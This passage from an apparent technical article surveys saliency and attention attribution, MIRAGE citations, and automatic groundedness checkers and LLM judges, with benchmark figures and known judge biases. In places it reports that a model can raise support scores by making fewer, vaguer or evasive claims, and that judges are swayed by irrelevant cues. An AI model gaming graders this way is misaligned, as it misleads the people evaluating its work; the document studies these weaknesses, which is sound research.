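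Plain gradients passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients, gave nearly the same maps after the parameters were randomized. Gradient times input and integrated gradients were harder to judge. The sign of their scores changed as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map, so a person could easily have mistaken it for a real explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which highlights plausible parts of an image without using a trained model.

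However, the results of these tests depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. Passing is also only a minimum requirement, because a method can respond to the parameters and still rank the inputs badly.

Bastings and colleagues designed a text test with known answers. They added artificial tokens to some training examples and let those tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, one token meant a positive label and another a negative one. In a harder version, both tokens were present, and whichever came first determined the label. The trained models got almost 100% of the examples containing these tokens right, while models without this training performed at chance. The researchers therefore knew which tokens were important and could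 count how many of them each method ranked at the top.

The best method depended on the model. For BERT, a language model from Google, using the size of the gradient found at least 99% of the shortcut tokens in seven of nine settings. For an older recurrent network, it found only about half of them in six of nine settings. Gradient times input found the single-token shortcut every time in the recurrent network, but only 29% to 59% of the time in BERT. The success rate of integrated gradients on BERT ranged from 10% to 99%, depending on the data and the settings, including the baseline used to represent missing information.

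Even a heat map that scored perfectly on the version with ordered tokens would only highlight both tokens, without showing that their order determined the label. Copying the leave figure nearest to Dana's name is the same kind of shortcut.

### Newer results on large language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms many of these problems in larger models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction survived. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, the highest-scoring tokens preserved less of the prediction than the typical random set. Most of these cases involved gradient scores, which were sometimes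 highest for words like "a" at the start of a sentence.

The result also depended on how the researchers removed the other tokens. For one Llama model on an entailment task, the tokens with the most attention beat 86% of the random sets when the researchers deleted the rest, but only 43% when they replaced the rest with words from other examples. For a Qwen model on the same task, both procedures gave about 77%. That agreement is stronger evidence that attention had picked out tokens the model relied on. In three models, these results had no detectable correlation with how well the salient words matched the ones people had marked as reasons. So if a heat map looks sensible, that is only weak evidence that it describes the model correctly.

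There is also far more attention to read than in 2019. A model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer has 1,152 sets of weights, and averaging them all can give quite inaccurate results. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead learns how much to trust each head. Its method, AT2, deletes random sets of tokens from training examples, measures how the output changes, and fits a coefficient $w_h$ for every head $h$ to predict those changes. The score of a token in a new prompt is then

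$$s_i = \sum_h w_h\, \alpha_i^{(h)}$$

AT2 was about as accurate as methods that perform deletions for every new answer, and several times more efficient. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same idea to estimate which parts of an image a reasoning model relies on. With this approach, attention scores can be interpreted as predictions of what a deletion would do. But they can't measure groundedness any better than the deletions themselves do, so a fact that the context states twice may still get a low score.

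Attribution is also harder when a model writes out intermediate steps. If it first writes "Dana was hired in 2022, so the second rule applies" and then "20 days", the number may depend mostly on the model's own sentence. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, describe an airline assistant that told a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Attribution gave its highest score to a message confirming the cancellation, which contained nothing about insurance. The claim was actually based on the customer's health reason and a record of the insurance, both from several turns earlier.

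Tang and colleagues address this by repeating the attribution on each intermediate message until they reach the original sources. Across four models, the share of original sources found rose from 11–38% to 82–94%. But language models produced most of the reference answers, and some of the conversations came from a different model than the one whose attention the researchers read. The results therefore show that the method can trace where information appeared in a conversation, not that the model used it to write the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also follows influence through a model's intermediate steps. On two question sets, its method scored better than direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 11%.

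### MIRAGE: from salience to citations

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) apply salience to retrieval in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their two-step method, MIRAGE, produces citations from a model's internal computations instead of asking the model to write them.

The first step finds the tokens in the answer that the context affected. MIRAGE runs the model with and without the retrieved documents, keeping the answer so far the same, and compares the two probability distributions for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

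$$m_i = \sum_y P_{\text{ctx}}(y) \ln \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(y)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(y)}$$

Suppose that without the handbook, a model gives "25" a probability of 0.45, "20" a probability of 0.30, and everything else 0.25. With the handbook, these become 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03. If we treat "everything else" as one token, the divergence between the two distributions is about 0.89. By default, a token counts as context-sensitive if its divergence is more than one standard deviation above the average for the answer.

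The second step looks for the parts of the context responsible. Without the handbook this model would have written "25", so MIRAGE computes how strongly each context token affects the difference between the probabilities of "20" and "25":

$$a_j = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_j} \big( p(\text{20}) - p(\text{25}) \big) \right\rVert$$

The method then keeps the highest-scoring tokens, for example the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. Asking why the model wrote "20" *instead of* "25" is more useful than asking why it wrote "20", because the hire year distinguishes the two answers. Saturation can still hide the hire year's influence.

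The first step can miss a document's influence when the model would probably have given the same answer without it. If a second model gives "20" a probability of 0.90 without the handbook and 0.93 with it, the divergence is below 0.01. MIRAGE would then probably not cite the handbook, even if the model had correctly applied its rule. Abbas and colleagues tested similar with-and-without comparisons, though not MIRAGE itself, and concluded that they measure a model's prior knowledge more than its use of the context.

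Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgements on 1,144 test examples in five languages. MIRAGE agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time with a threshold tuned on 142 labelled examples, and 83.4% without tuning. An entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters, working from machine translations, reached 84.2%. MIRAGE did well for a method that needs no separate classifier, but the annotators had judged whether each document *supported* the answer and couldn't see whether the model had used it.

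A method that perfectly tracked which documents a model's answer depends on should sometimes disagree with annotators' labels of which documents support it. If a model answers "Berlin" from memory while a supporting page is in its prompt, the annotator will label the page as supporting the answer, but the method should not cite it. High agreement with the labels shows that the documents MIRAGE picks usually support the answer, which makes its citations useful to readers. Qi and colleagues say the comparison is not meant to establish which method is most faithful to the model.

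The longer answers had no human labels, so the entailment classifier served as the judge. On one model, MIRAGE's citations got an F1 score of 45.6, compared with 30.6 for citations the model wrote itself. On another model, the scores were 27.6 and 26.0. These scores again measure support, and the classifier makes mistakes. One answer stated that entering a code on the keypad *prevents* false alarms, while the document said only that it stops the siren. The classifier accepted the document as support, but MIRAGE cited nothing.

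Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE, and it is one if the goal is to avoid unsupported citations. It is less convincing as evidence about influence. The answer's wording is so close to the document's that the model may well have taken the idea from the document and got it wrong. If so, the document influenced the answer and MIRAGE failed to detect it.

### Using salience to choose what to test

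Salience is most useful for suggesting experiments. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses attribution scores to decide which parts of an input to change, then examines the resulting failures for signs of shortcuts, such as relying too much on names or topical keywords. *Evaluating LLMs (Part 2)* similarly suggests replacing the most salient words in a context with logical synonyms. If the answer changes even though the meaning has not, the model was relying on the wording.

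For Dana's question, a heat map with a strong "20" and a weak "2022" suggests that the model may be copying the nearest figure. Two edits from the last section can test this, reversing the order of the rules or changing her hire year to 2018. Testing only the salient words would leave out the second edit, because "2022" had one of the lowest scores in the context. Shortcuts based on order or layout are also easy to miss, because no single word represents them. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple positional rule from a dozen highlighted words.

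## How do automatic checks decide whether the context supports an answer?

Checking support is easier than tracing a word's influence, but it still takes people a long time. When Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to check about 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, the work took around ten hours. Most evaluators therefore use software. *Built-in LLM judges*, a documentation page from the data company Databricks, lists separate judges for groundedness, correctness, relevance and whether the retrieved context is sufficient. The groundedness judge, despite its name, measures only whether the context supports the answer. It needs no reference answer, so a company can run it on live questions that nobody has answered in advance.

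### From an answer to a score

Most checkers work in four steps. They split the answer into claims, find the evidence for each claim, judge each pair, and combine the verdicts. The simplest way to combine them is to calculate precision, the share of claims that the context supports:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Suppose a model tells Dana: "Dana was hired in 2022. Staff hired from 2020 on receive 20 days, so Dana gets 20 days, and she can carry five of them over." A splitter might turn this into four claims:

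1. Dana was hired in 2022.
2. Staff hired from 2020 on receive 20 days of leave.
3. Dana gets 20 days of leave.
4. Dana can carry over five days of leave.

The handbook supports the first three of the four claims, so the score is 0.75. The splitter also replaced "she" and "them" with what they refer to, because a judge shown only "she can carry five of them over" couldn't tell what the claim was about.

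However, nothing in the answer fixes the number of claims at four. Other splitters would divide it differently:

| How the splitter divides the answer | Supported claims | All claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer is one claim | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each sentence is one claim | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| The four claims above | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Claim 4 becomes "Dana can carry leave over" and "The limit is five days" | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
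| Claim 2 becomes "Some staff receive 20 days" and "The 20-day rule covers staff hired from 2020 on" | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |

The answer, the handbook and the judge's standards are the same in every row. Scores from two tools are therefore hard to compare unless both use the same splitter. Careless splitting can also change the meaning of a claim. If claim 2 is shortened to "Staff receive 20 days of leave", the handbook contradicts it, and the answer loses credit for a claim it doesn't contain.

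A model can also raise its score under this formula by making fewer or vaguer claims. To address this, Fan and colleagues judge up to five randomly chosen claims from each response. This makes long and short responses easier to compare, but a model can still raise its score by sticking to safe generalities.

The second step, finding evidence, is easy for three handbook sentences because the judge can read them all. With long documents, many checkers look only at the passages that seem most relevant. Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, instead have a language model turn the documents into a database and then write queries to look up what the answer claims. In one example, a model answered that the passages didn't give the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The query returned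 a typical range of $100 to $300 per square foot, so the checker, called TeQHallu, flagged a conflict. A database is useful for claims that information is missing, because the judge has to check the whole text to confirm them. But the results depend on how completely the model converts the documents. When the researchers inspected 50 documents for each of three tasks, the database captured everything in the source 85% of the time.

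Some tools replace the plain average in the last step. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, gives each claim a weight for the type of evidence behind it, close to 1 for a value that a software tool returned and lower for an inference. The judge sorts the claims into four groups: grounded, ungrounded, contradicted, and "complementary", which means a valid extra perspective that conflicts with nothing else. If $G$, $U$, $X$ and $K$ are the total weights of these groups, the score is

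$$S = \frac{G + K}{G + U + \rho X + K}$$

Kamelhar calls $\rho$ a contradiction penalty, but it can't exceed 1. At 1, a contradicted claim lowers the score as much as an unsupported claim of the same weight, and at lower values it lowers the score less. If the handbook explicitly prohibited carrying days over, Claim 4 would contradict it. With equal weights and $\rho = 0.5$, Dana's answer would then score 0.86 instead of 0.75, even though the answer would be worse.

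### Entailment classifiers

The oldest type of judge still in wide use is a classifier trained on textual entailment. It takes the evidence and the claim together as input and outputs probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neither. Given the handbook and "Dana can carry over five days of leave", a good classifier puts most of the probability on "neither". The checker accepts a claim when the probability of entailment is above a threshold, often 0.5.

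The 2022 TRUE benchmark helped establish this approach. It combined 11 datasets in which people had labelled texts as consistent or inconsistent with a source, and large entailment classifiers were among the best methods tested. Researchers have since used TRUE's 11-billion-parameter classifier to judge citations.

These classifiers mostly learned from pairs of short texts, whereas retrieved documents can be long. AlignScore, a checker from 2023, deals with this by cutting the context into chunks of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences. If $a(c_i, s_j)$ is the classifier's score for chunk $c_i$ and sentence $s_j$, an answer with $n$ sentences gets

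$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i\, a(c_i, s_j)$$

Each sentence therefore needs a single chunk that supports it. In a real handbook, the leave rules might be on page 3 and the list of staff on page 40. No single chunk would then entail that Dana gets 20 days, so a correct inference could fail the check. Taking the maximum also discards every chunk's score except the highest, so the check could miss a note on page 41 that Dana works part-time.

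Training on entailment seems to help with the related task of judging whether a context is sufficient. In their paper on *SIRIN*, a toolkit that combines many checkers, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) trained two small classifiers to decide whether a passage answers a question. The one already trained on entailment reached an AUROC of 91.3%, while the other, a general-purpose text encoder, stayed at 50%, which is chance. The two differ in more than their training, so this result is only suggestive. When the researchers trained both types of encoder to find unsupported statements in news summaries, neither got above 63%.

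### Small checkers trained for the job

A second group of checkers is trained on examples made for this purpose. One of them is MiniCheck, a 2024 model with 770 million parameters. For its training data, GPT-4 wrote documents that support a claim only when two sentences are combined, and then versions without one of those sentences. The second version still closely resembles the claim but no longer supports it. This teaches the checker to look for all the necessary information, which in Dana's case means the hire date as well as the rule. MiniCheck roughly matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

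Other checkers in this group assess the answer without splitting it into claims. LettuceDetect labels individual tokens as supported or unsupported, so it can highlight the parts of an answer that the context doesn't support. HHEM, from the retrieval company Vectara, takes a source and a summary and returns a single number between 0 and 1.

With enough labelled examples, even a small general model becomes a good checker. Parchiev and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on answers to questions about retrieved passages. Its AUROC was 76.1% with instructions alone and 93.5% after training on human labels. GPT-5.4-mini, a newer commercial model, got 88.8%, also with instructions alone.

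### Language models as judges

Evaluators without labelled data usually prompt a general language model to check support. RAGAS, a popular evaluation toolkit, computes its *faithfulness* score this way. As Kamelhar describes it, a language model breaks the answer into atomic statements, and the score is the share of them that the retrieved context supports. This is the formula from the start of this section, so "faithfulness" here means support. TruLens, another toolkit, also uses a language model to judge groundedness, and it reports that score alongside scores for the relevance of the context to the question and the relevance of the answer.

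Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, print the instructions they gave their judges. In one of the versions they selected, they tell the judge to go through the response sentence by sentence, give each sentence one of four labels, explain the choice and quote the evidence. The quoted text has to support the sentence in full, and the judge may join several excerpts together. They also warn it to be strict: "You should not employ world knowledge unless it is truly trivial." If each statement in Dana's answer had its own sentence, a judge following these instructions might return this, leaving out the explanations:

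| Sentence | Label | Quoted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dana was hired in 2022. | Supported | "Dana was hired in 2022." |
| So Dana gets 20 days. | Supported | "Staff hired from 2020 on receive 20 days. Dana was hired in 2022." |
| She can carry five of them over. | Unsupported | None |
| Enjoy your holiday! | Needs no support | None |

The fourth label keeps greetings and good wishes out of the score. The instruction about world knowledge differs between evaluators, and other judge prompts explicitly allow valid inferences and basic facts such as 2 + 2 = 4.

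A judge's verdicts change a lot when it checks a response one sentence at a time. Jacovi and colleagues compared seven prompts on about 400 responses that people had labelled. When they asked GPT-4o for one verdict on the whole response, it accepted 94% of the responses that people had marked as ungrounded. When they told it to check each sentence, it accepted only 32%, but it also wrongly rejected 17% of the grounded responses, up from 1%.

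Vukovic and colleagues also found that splitting helped, but for the opposite reason. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged too many responses when it gave a single verdict. On question answering, it caught 97.5% of the responses with errors, but about seven in ten of the responses it flagged had none. Checking claim by claim produced slightly fewer false alarms but missed a few more real errors. Splitting seems to make judges look at the evidence, and whether that makes them stricter or more lenient depends on which mistakes they were making before.

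FACTS Grounding combines verdicts more strictly than RAGAS. A response fails if it contains even one ungrounded claim, so Dana's four-claim answer would score 0 instead of 0.75. The first version used three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and averaged their results because models tend to favour their own writing.

A model can pass a strict rule like this by saying very little. "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is safe when the source is a financial report, but it's useless to someone who asked for the reasons. So the judges also decide whether a response is *eligible*, meaning it sufficiently addresses the request. In the first version, a response failed this test only if all three judges rejected it. The filter lowered scores by 1 to 5 percentage points, so most models weren't gaining much from evasive answers.

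Showing a judge mistakes that people have already found can also improve it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces *FaithJudge*, which gives the judge labelled errors from other models' responses to the same article. FaithJudge agreed with people notably more often than earlier automatic methods did. The approach suits a fixed benchmark, where every model gets the same articles. A company checking answers about its own handbook would first need people to label mistakes in answers about that handbook.

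### The labelled data behind the checkers

To find out how good a checker is, researchers compare it with human labels. One of the main collections is RAGTruth, with nearly 18,000 responses from models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. The models answered questions from web passages, summarised news stories, and turned structured data about businesses into descriptions. Annotators then marked the parts of each response that the source didn't support, which the field calls *hallucinations*. They sorted them into four types, shown here with mistakes that a model could make about the handbook:

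| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Evident conflict | "Dana gets 25 days." |
| Subtle conflict | "Staff hired after 2020 receive 20 days." (The handbook includes those hired in 2020.) |
| Evident baseless information | "Dana can carry five days over." |
| Subtle baseless information | "Dana gets 20 days a year." (The handbook gives no period.) |

The test set has 900 responses for each task. Researchers usually ask only whether a checker can tell which responses contain at least one error. They report F1, which here combines the share of bad responses that the checker catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The results below come from Vukovic and colleagues, except for GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-4B, which Parchiev and colleagues tested:

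| Checker | Question answering | Summaries | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one verdict per response | 45.9 | 54.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, claim by claim | 50.8 | 60.4 | 86.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a database (TeQHallu) | 58.5 | 66.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, instructions only | 60.0 | 57.3 | 86.2 |
| LettuceDetect, 396 million parameters, trained | 70.2 | 59.7 | 88.5 |
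| RAG-HAT, 8 billion parameters, trained | 74.8 | 67.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 71.4 | 71.6 | 91.0 |

The high scores in the last column are misleading. About 64% of the business descriptions contain an error, so a checker that flagged every description would get an F1 of 78.3. One of the small encoders that Parchiev and colleagues trained got exactly that score, but its AUROC was 49%, no better than chance. The first two columns are more informative because errors are less common there.

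In those columns, the trained checkers mostly beat much larger models that worked from instructions. Part of their advantage may be that they learned the habits of RAGTruth's annotators, such as how much rewording to accept. Their training and test responses also came from the same generation of models. Models from that generation, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now old, and a checker trained on their mistakes may do worse on those of newer models.

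The MiniCheck team's benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 existing datasets, including RAGTruth, and has about 29,000 test examples. Each pairs a document with a claim that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. The documents include news stories, meeting transcripts and web pages that a model cited. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing at random or accepting every claim gives 50%. The original MiniCheck and GPT-4 both scored about 75%, and a later version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters reached about 77%.

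A checker at this level can still be useful as a filter. Parchiev and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to add two checks to a system that answers questions from records of past conversations. One checked whether the retrieved records were sufficient, and the other checked whether they supported the answer. Accuracy on the answers users received rose from 62.4% to 79.3%, and the share of unfaithful answers fell from 20.2% to 9.8%. But the system withheld an answer to more than a third of the questions.

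### How models score on support

Published leaderboards use these checkers to compare models. Their scores measure whether the context supports an answer, not whether the model used the context to produce it. In FACTS Grounding, for example, Jacovi and colleagues use documents from the internet and acknowledge that models may have seen them in training. They argue that the benchmark is still valid because the requests are new and because it tests whether a model can answer exclusively from the document. But the judges receive only the document, the request and the response, so a model that answers from memory can still pass if the document supports its answer.

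In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published results for a second version of FACTS Grounding. It has the same 1,719 prompts but two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. These are the percentages of responses that passed, with margins of error of 2 to 3 points:

| Model | Responses that passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
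| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| o3 | 36.2 |

Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Knowing more evidently doesn't make a model better at keeping to a document, either. Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro at answering questions from memory (76.4% against 63.2%) and with a search engine (83.8% against 63.9%), but slightly lower at keeping to a document.

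These scores depend heavily on the judges. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, more than 13 points above the score in the table. The two versions of the model may differ somewhat, but the change of judges probably explains most of the gap.

Cheng and colleagues also tried the new judges on 320 responses that people had labelled. Working back from their figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about half of the ungrounded responses and rejected a sixth of the grounded ones. GPT-5 accepted about a third of the ungrounded responses and rejected more than a quarter of the grounded ones. If the judges made mistakes at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model whose responses were all grounded would score only about 78, which would put Gemini 2.5 Pro close to the maximum. But the rates can't be the same for every model,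 because a model with no grounded responses would then score about 42, and o3 scored less than that. The ranking is therefore more informative than the percentages, and small differences in rank don't mean much.

The results also look worse because the judges score whole responses, as Oumi did with AI Overviews, rather than individual claims.

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* uses a simpler task, in which each model summarises a set of articles. HHEM scores every summary, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. By August 2025, the best models had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 1.3%, which made them hard to tell apart. In late 2025, Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, many of them longer and more technical, including legal and medical texts. The lowest rate at launch was 3.3%, for the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%,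 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

The pattern continued in 2026. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* gives Vectara's hallucination rates for May as 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3% for GPT-5.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. CodingFleet attributes the advanced models' poor results to their long chains of reasoning, which can drift away from the source. Vectara's instruction not to infer anything may also contribute. A capable model that draws a correct conclusion from the article breaks this rule, and HHEM may count that against it.

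FaithJudge's leaderboard ranks the models in a different order again. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.7% and GPT-4o at 15.9%. Flash had no clear advantage over the larger Pro model on these articles.

HalluHard (Fan et al., February 2026) is a much harder benchmark. Models answer questions about law, medicine, research and programming over three turns of conversation without being given any documents, and have to cite sources for their claims. Outside programming, a judge takes up to five claims from each response and searches the web for evidence in up to five rounds. It opens the full text of promising sources, including PDFs, and keeps the most relevant 1,500 words or so. It then checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check.

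Automatic judges are less reliable at checking whether a source supports a claim than whether the source exists. On the claims that the postgraduate students checked, the judge agreed with their consensus 97.0% of the time on existence and 87.9% of the time on support. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the support judgements. An older judge that reads only search snippets reached 81.8% on support, partly because the decisive sentence is often deep inside a document.

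Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0%, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning averaged 53.8%. Search reduced these rates to 30.2% and 38.2%. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions and marks each response as a whole, so these averages combine two kinds of measurement.

Web search mostly stopped the models from inventing sources. On research questions, only 6.4% of GPT-5.2's claims with web search had a faulty reference, but 51.6% attributed something to the source that it didn't support. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 7.0% and 29.5%. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but claimed that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA was limited to questions whose answers would not change over time. Fan and colleagues point out that many research papers are available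 mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model that finds the right paper but can't open it has to guess what it contains.

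## Can surface features mislead the checks themselves?

A checker is also a model and can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, just as a model can answer "20" by copying the nearest figure. Benchmark scores won't reveal this if the shortcut also works on the benchmark's examples. Researchers found two such shortcuts in entailment classifiers in 2018 and 2019, and newer work has found related weaknesses in language-model judges.

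### Judging the claim without the document

Many entailment classifiers were trained on two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. The datasets' creators showed crowd workers a sentence and asked them to write three more: one definitely true given the first, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the workers' sentences alone. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI and 52–54% on MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

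The workers' habits had given the labels away. When they needed a false sentence, they often used words like "nobody" or "never". For a true one, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For a sentence that might be true, they often added a reason or purpose, which made it longer. A classifier that had learned these habits could easily go wrong on this pair:

> Context: the three handbook sentences
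> Claim: "Nobody hired in 2022 gets 25 days of leave."

The handbook supports the claim, but "nobody" points towards a contradiction.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three classifiers that saw both sentences. The best scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the examples that the claim-only classifier had got right, and 72.7% on those it had got wrong. So it was using the first sentence, but less than its overall score suggested.

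Generated training data has the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that claim-only classifiers also do well on entailment data written by language models. MiniCheck's training data should be less vulnerable, because it pairs each claim with both a supporting and a non-supporting document.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. These judges tend to prefer the more informative answer, whatever the image shows. They scored above 65% on the original test data, where always picking the more informative answer would have scored 68%. When the researchers raised the share of cases where the more informative answer was wrong from 32% to 50%, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

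### Judging by shared words

The second shortcut is to accept any claim whose words all appear in the context. It would fail here:

> Context: the three handbook sentences
> Claim: "Dana was hired before 2020."

Every word of the claim is in the handbook, which says the opposite.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS from such cases. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". They had reason to expect models trained on MultiNLI to fail on these cases, because its training data contained 2,158 examples in which the shortcut gave the right answer and only 261 in which it didn't.

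BERT, then one of the best models, scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, its accuracy was at least 95% when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When the shortcut failed, its accuracy was 16% on claims that rearranged the context's words and 4% on claims that copied an unbroken run of them, where guessing would have given 50%. It got every example wrong when the claim only swapped the subject and object. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, but they did equally well whether or not the shortcut worked.

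It is unclear how far this applies to current language-model judges, since recent tests have mostly covered other biases. One could run the experiment on them by rearranging the words of a supported claim so that the context no longer supports it.

### What the judge already believes

A large language model used as a judge has knowledge from outside the context, which can cause two opposite errors. It may pass a true claim that the context doesn't contain, such as "New Year's Day is a public holiday" when the context is Dana's handbook. It may also reject a claim that the context does contain because the claim conflicts with that outside knowledge. For example, Thomas Germain's blog post supports the claim that he won a hot-dog-eating championship, but a well-informed judge might reject it.

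McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, studied the first error by replacing premises with random ones. For example, the claim "George Bush is a politician from Texas" follows from the premise that he was governor of Texas, but not from the replacement premise that he resided there. Almost none of the new premises supported their claims, so the correct answer was nearly always no. The three models tested were about twice as likely to wrongly answer yes for claims they labeled true when asked separately.

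Those models are now old, but a more recent judge made the same kind of mistake. The data behind FaithJudge separates "unwanted" errors in summaries from "benign" additions, which are true but absent from the article. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, OpenAI's o3-mini judge passed 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted errors (19%) and 50 of 84 with benign additions (60%). Some of this gap may have other causes. Unwanted errors include outright contradictions, which are easier to spot, and human annotators often disagreed about the benign cases.

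The clearest evidence on the second error comes from *Judging Against the Reference* (2026). Lee, Hwang and colleagues asked judges to grade answers against a reference answer, then swapped in a wrong reference and an answer that matched it. A judge that follows its instructions should still mark that answer correct. The researchers also included mismatched pairs, so that guessing would score 50%.

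GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the researchers replaced the reference answers with random ones of the same type, such as one person's name for another's. It fell from 99.1% to 77.1% when the replacements were plausible wrong answers. The biggest losses came from rejecting answers that matched the new reference. When the researchers chose replacements that the judge already treated as correct, accuracy barely fell. This suggests that the judges could do the task but overrode references they treated as incorrect.

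Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists in larger models, but their results also show large improvements. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. On the science questions with random replacements, Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points, while a version trained to reason before answering lost 13.8. Newer judges may therefore be much less prone to this error, at least with short reference answers. The experiment didn't cover retrieved passages, which are longer and leave more room for interpretation.

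### Length and irrelevant cues

Longer answers often get lower groundedness scores, which may reflect real errors rather than a bias in the check. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length alone detects hallucinations about as well as many complex methods, because wrong answers tend to be longer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) considers several possible reasons for the link between length and errors. For example, a model may use its most reliable facts first and then run out of them.

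A longer answer is also more likely to fail under a rule that rejects a response for a single unsupported claim, even if its claims are just as reliable, as with the AI Overviews. The expected share of supported claims doesn't depend on length in this way.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested the effect of answer length on 150 pairs of answers and contexts, 50 for each of three lengths, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Short answers scored higher on faithfulness, meaning support from the context, but the advantage disappeared after a statistical correction for length. The paper attributes the advantage to short answers having fewer claims to check. That can't be the whole explanation for a score based on the share of supported claims, so the longer answers probably also contained riskier claims. A cleaner experiment would add supported sentences to an answer and test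 whether the judge's verdict on the original claims changes.

Two other studies did keep the evidence fixed and vary something irrelevant, though neither was about retrieval. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checked whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and scored the run 0.99. When the prompt included a false warning from an earlier screening, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the run 0.70 and failed it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added irrelevant details about an answer's source, date or author to prompts that asked judges to compare two answers. These details changed some verdicts, but the judges mostly didn't mention them in their explanations. So a judge's stated reasons are weak evidence of what led to its verdict.

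### Deleting text raises the score

Even a judge without any of these biases would reward a model for leaving things out. Deleting the unsupported claim from the four-claim answer about Dana raises its score from 0.75 to 1, as it should, but so does deleting everything except "Dana was hired in 2022".

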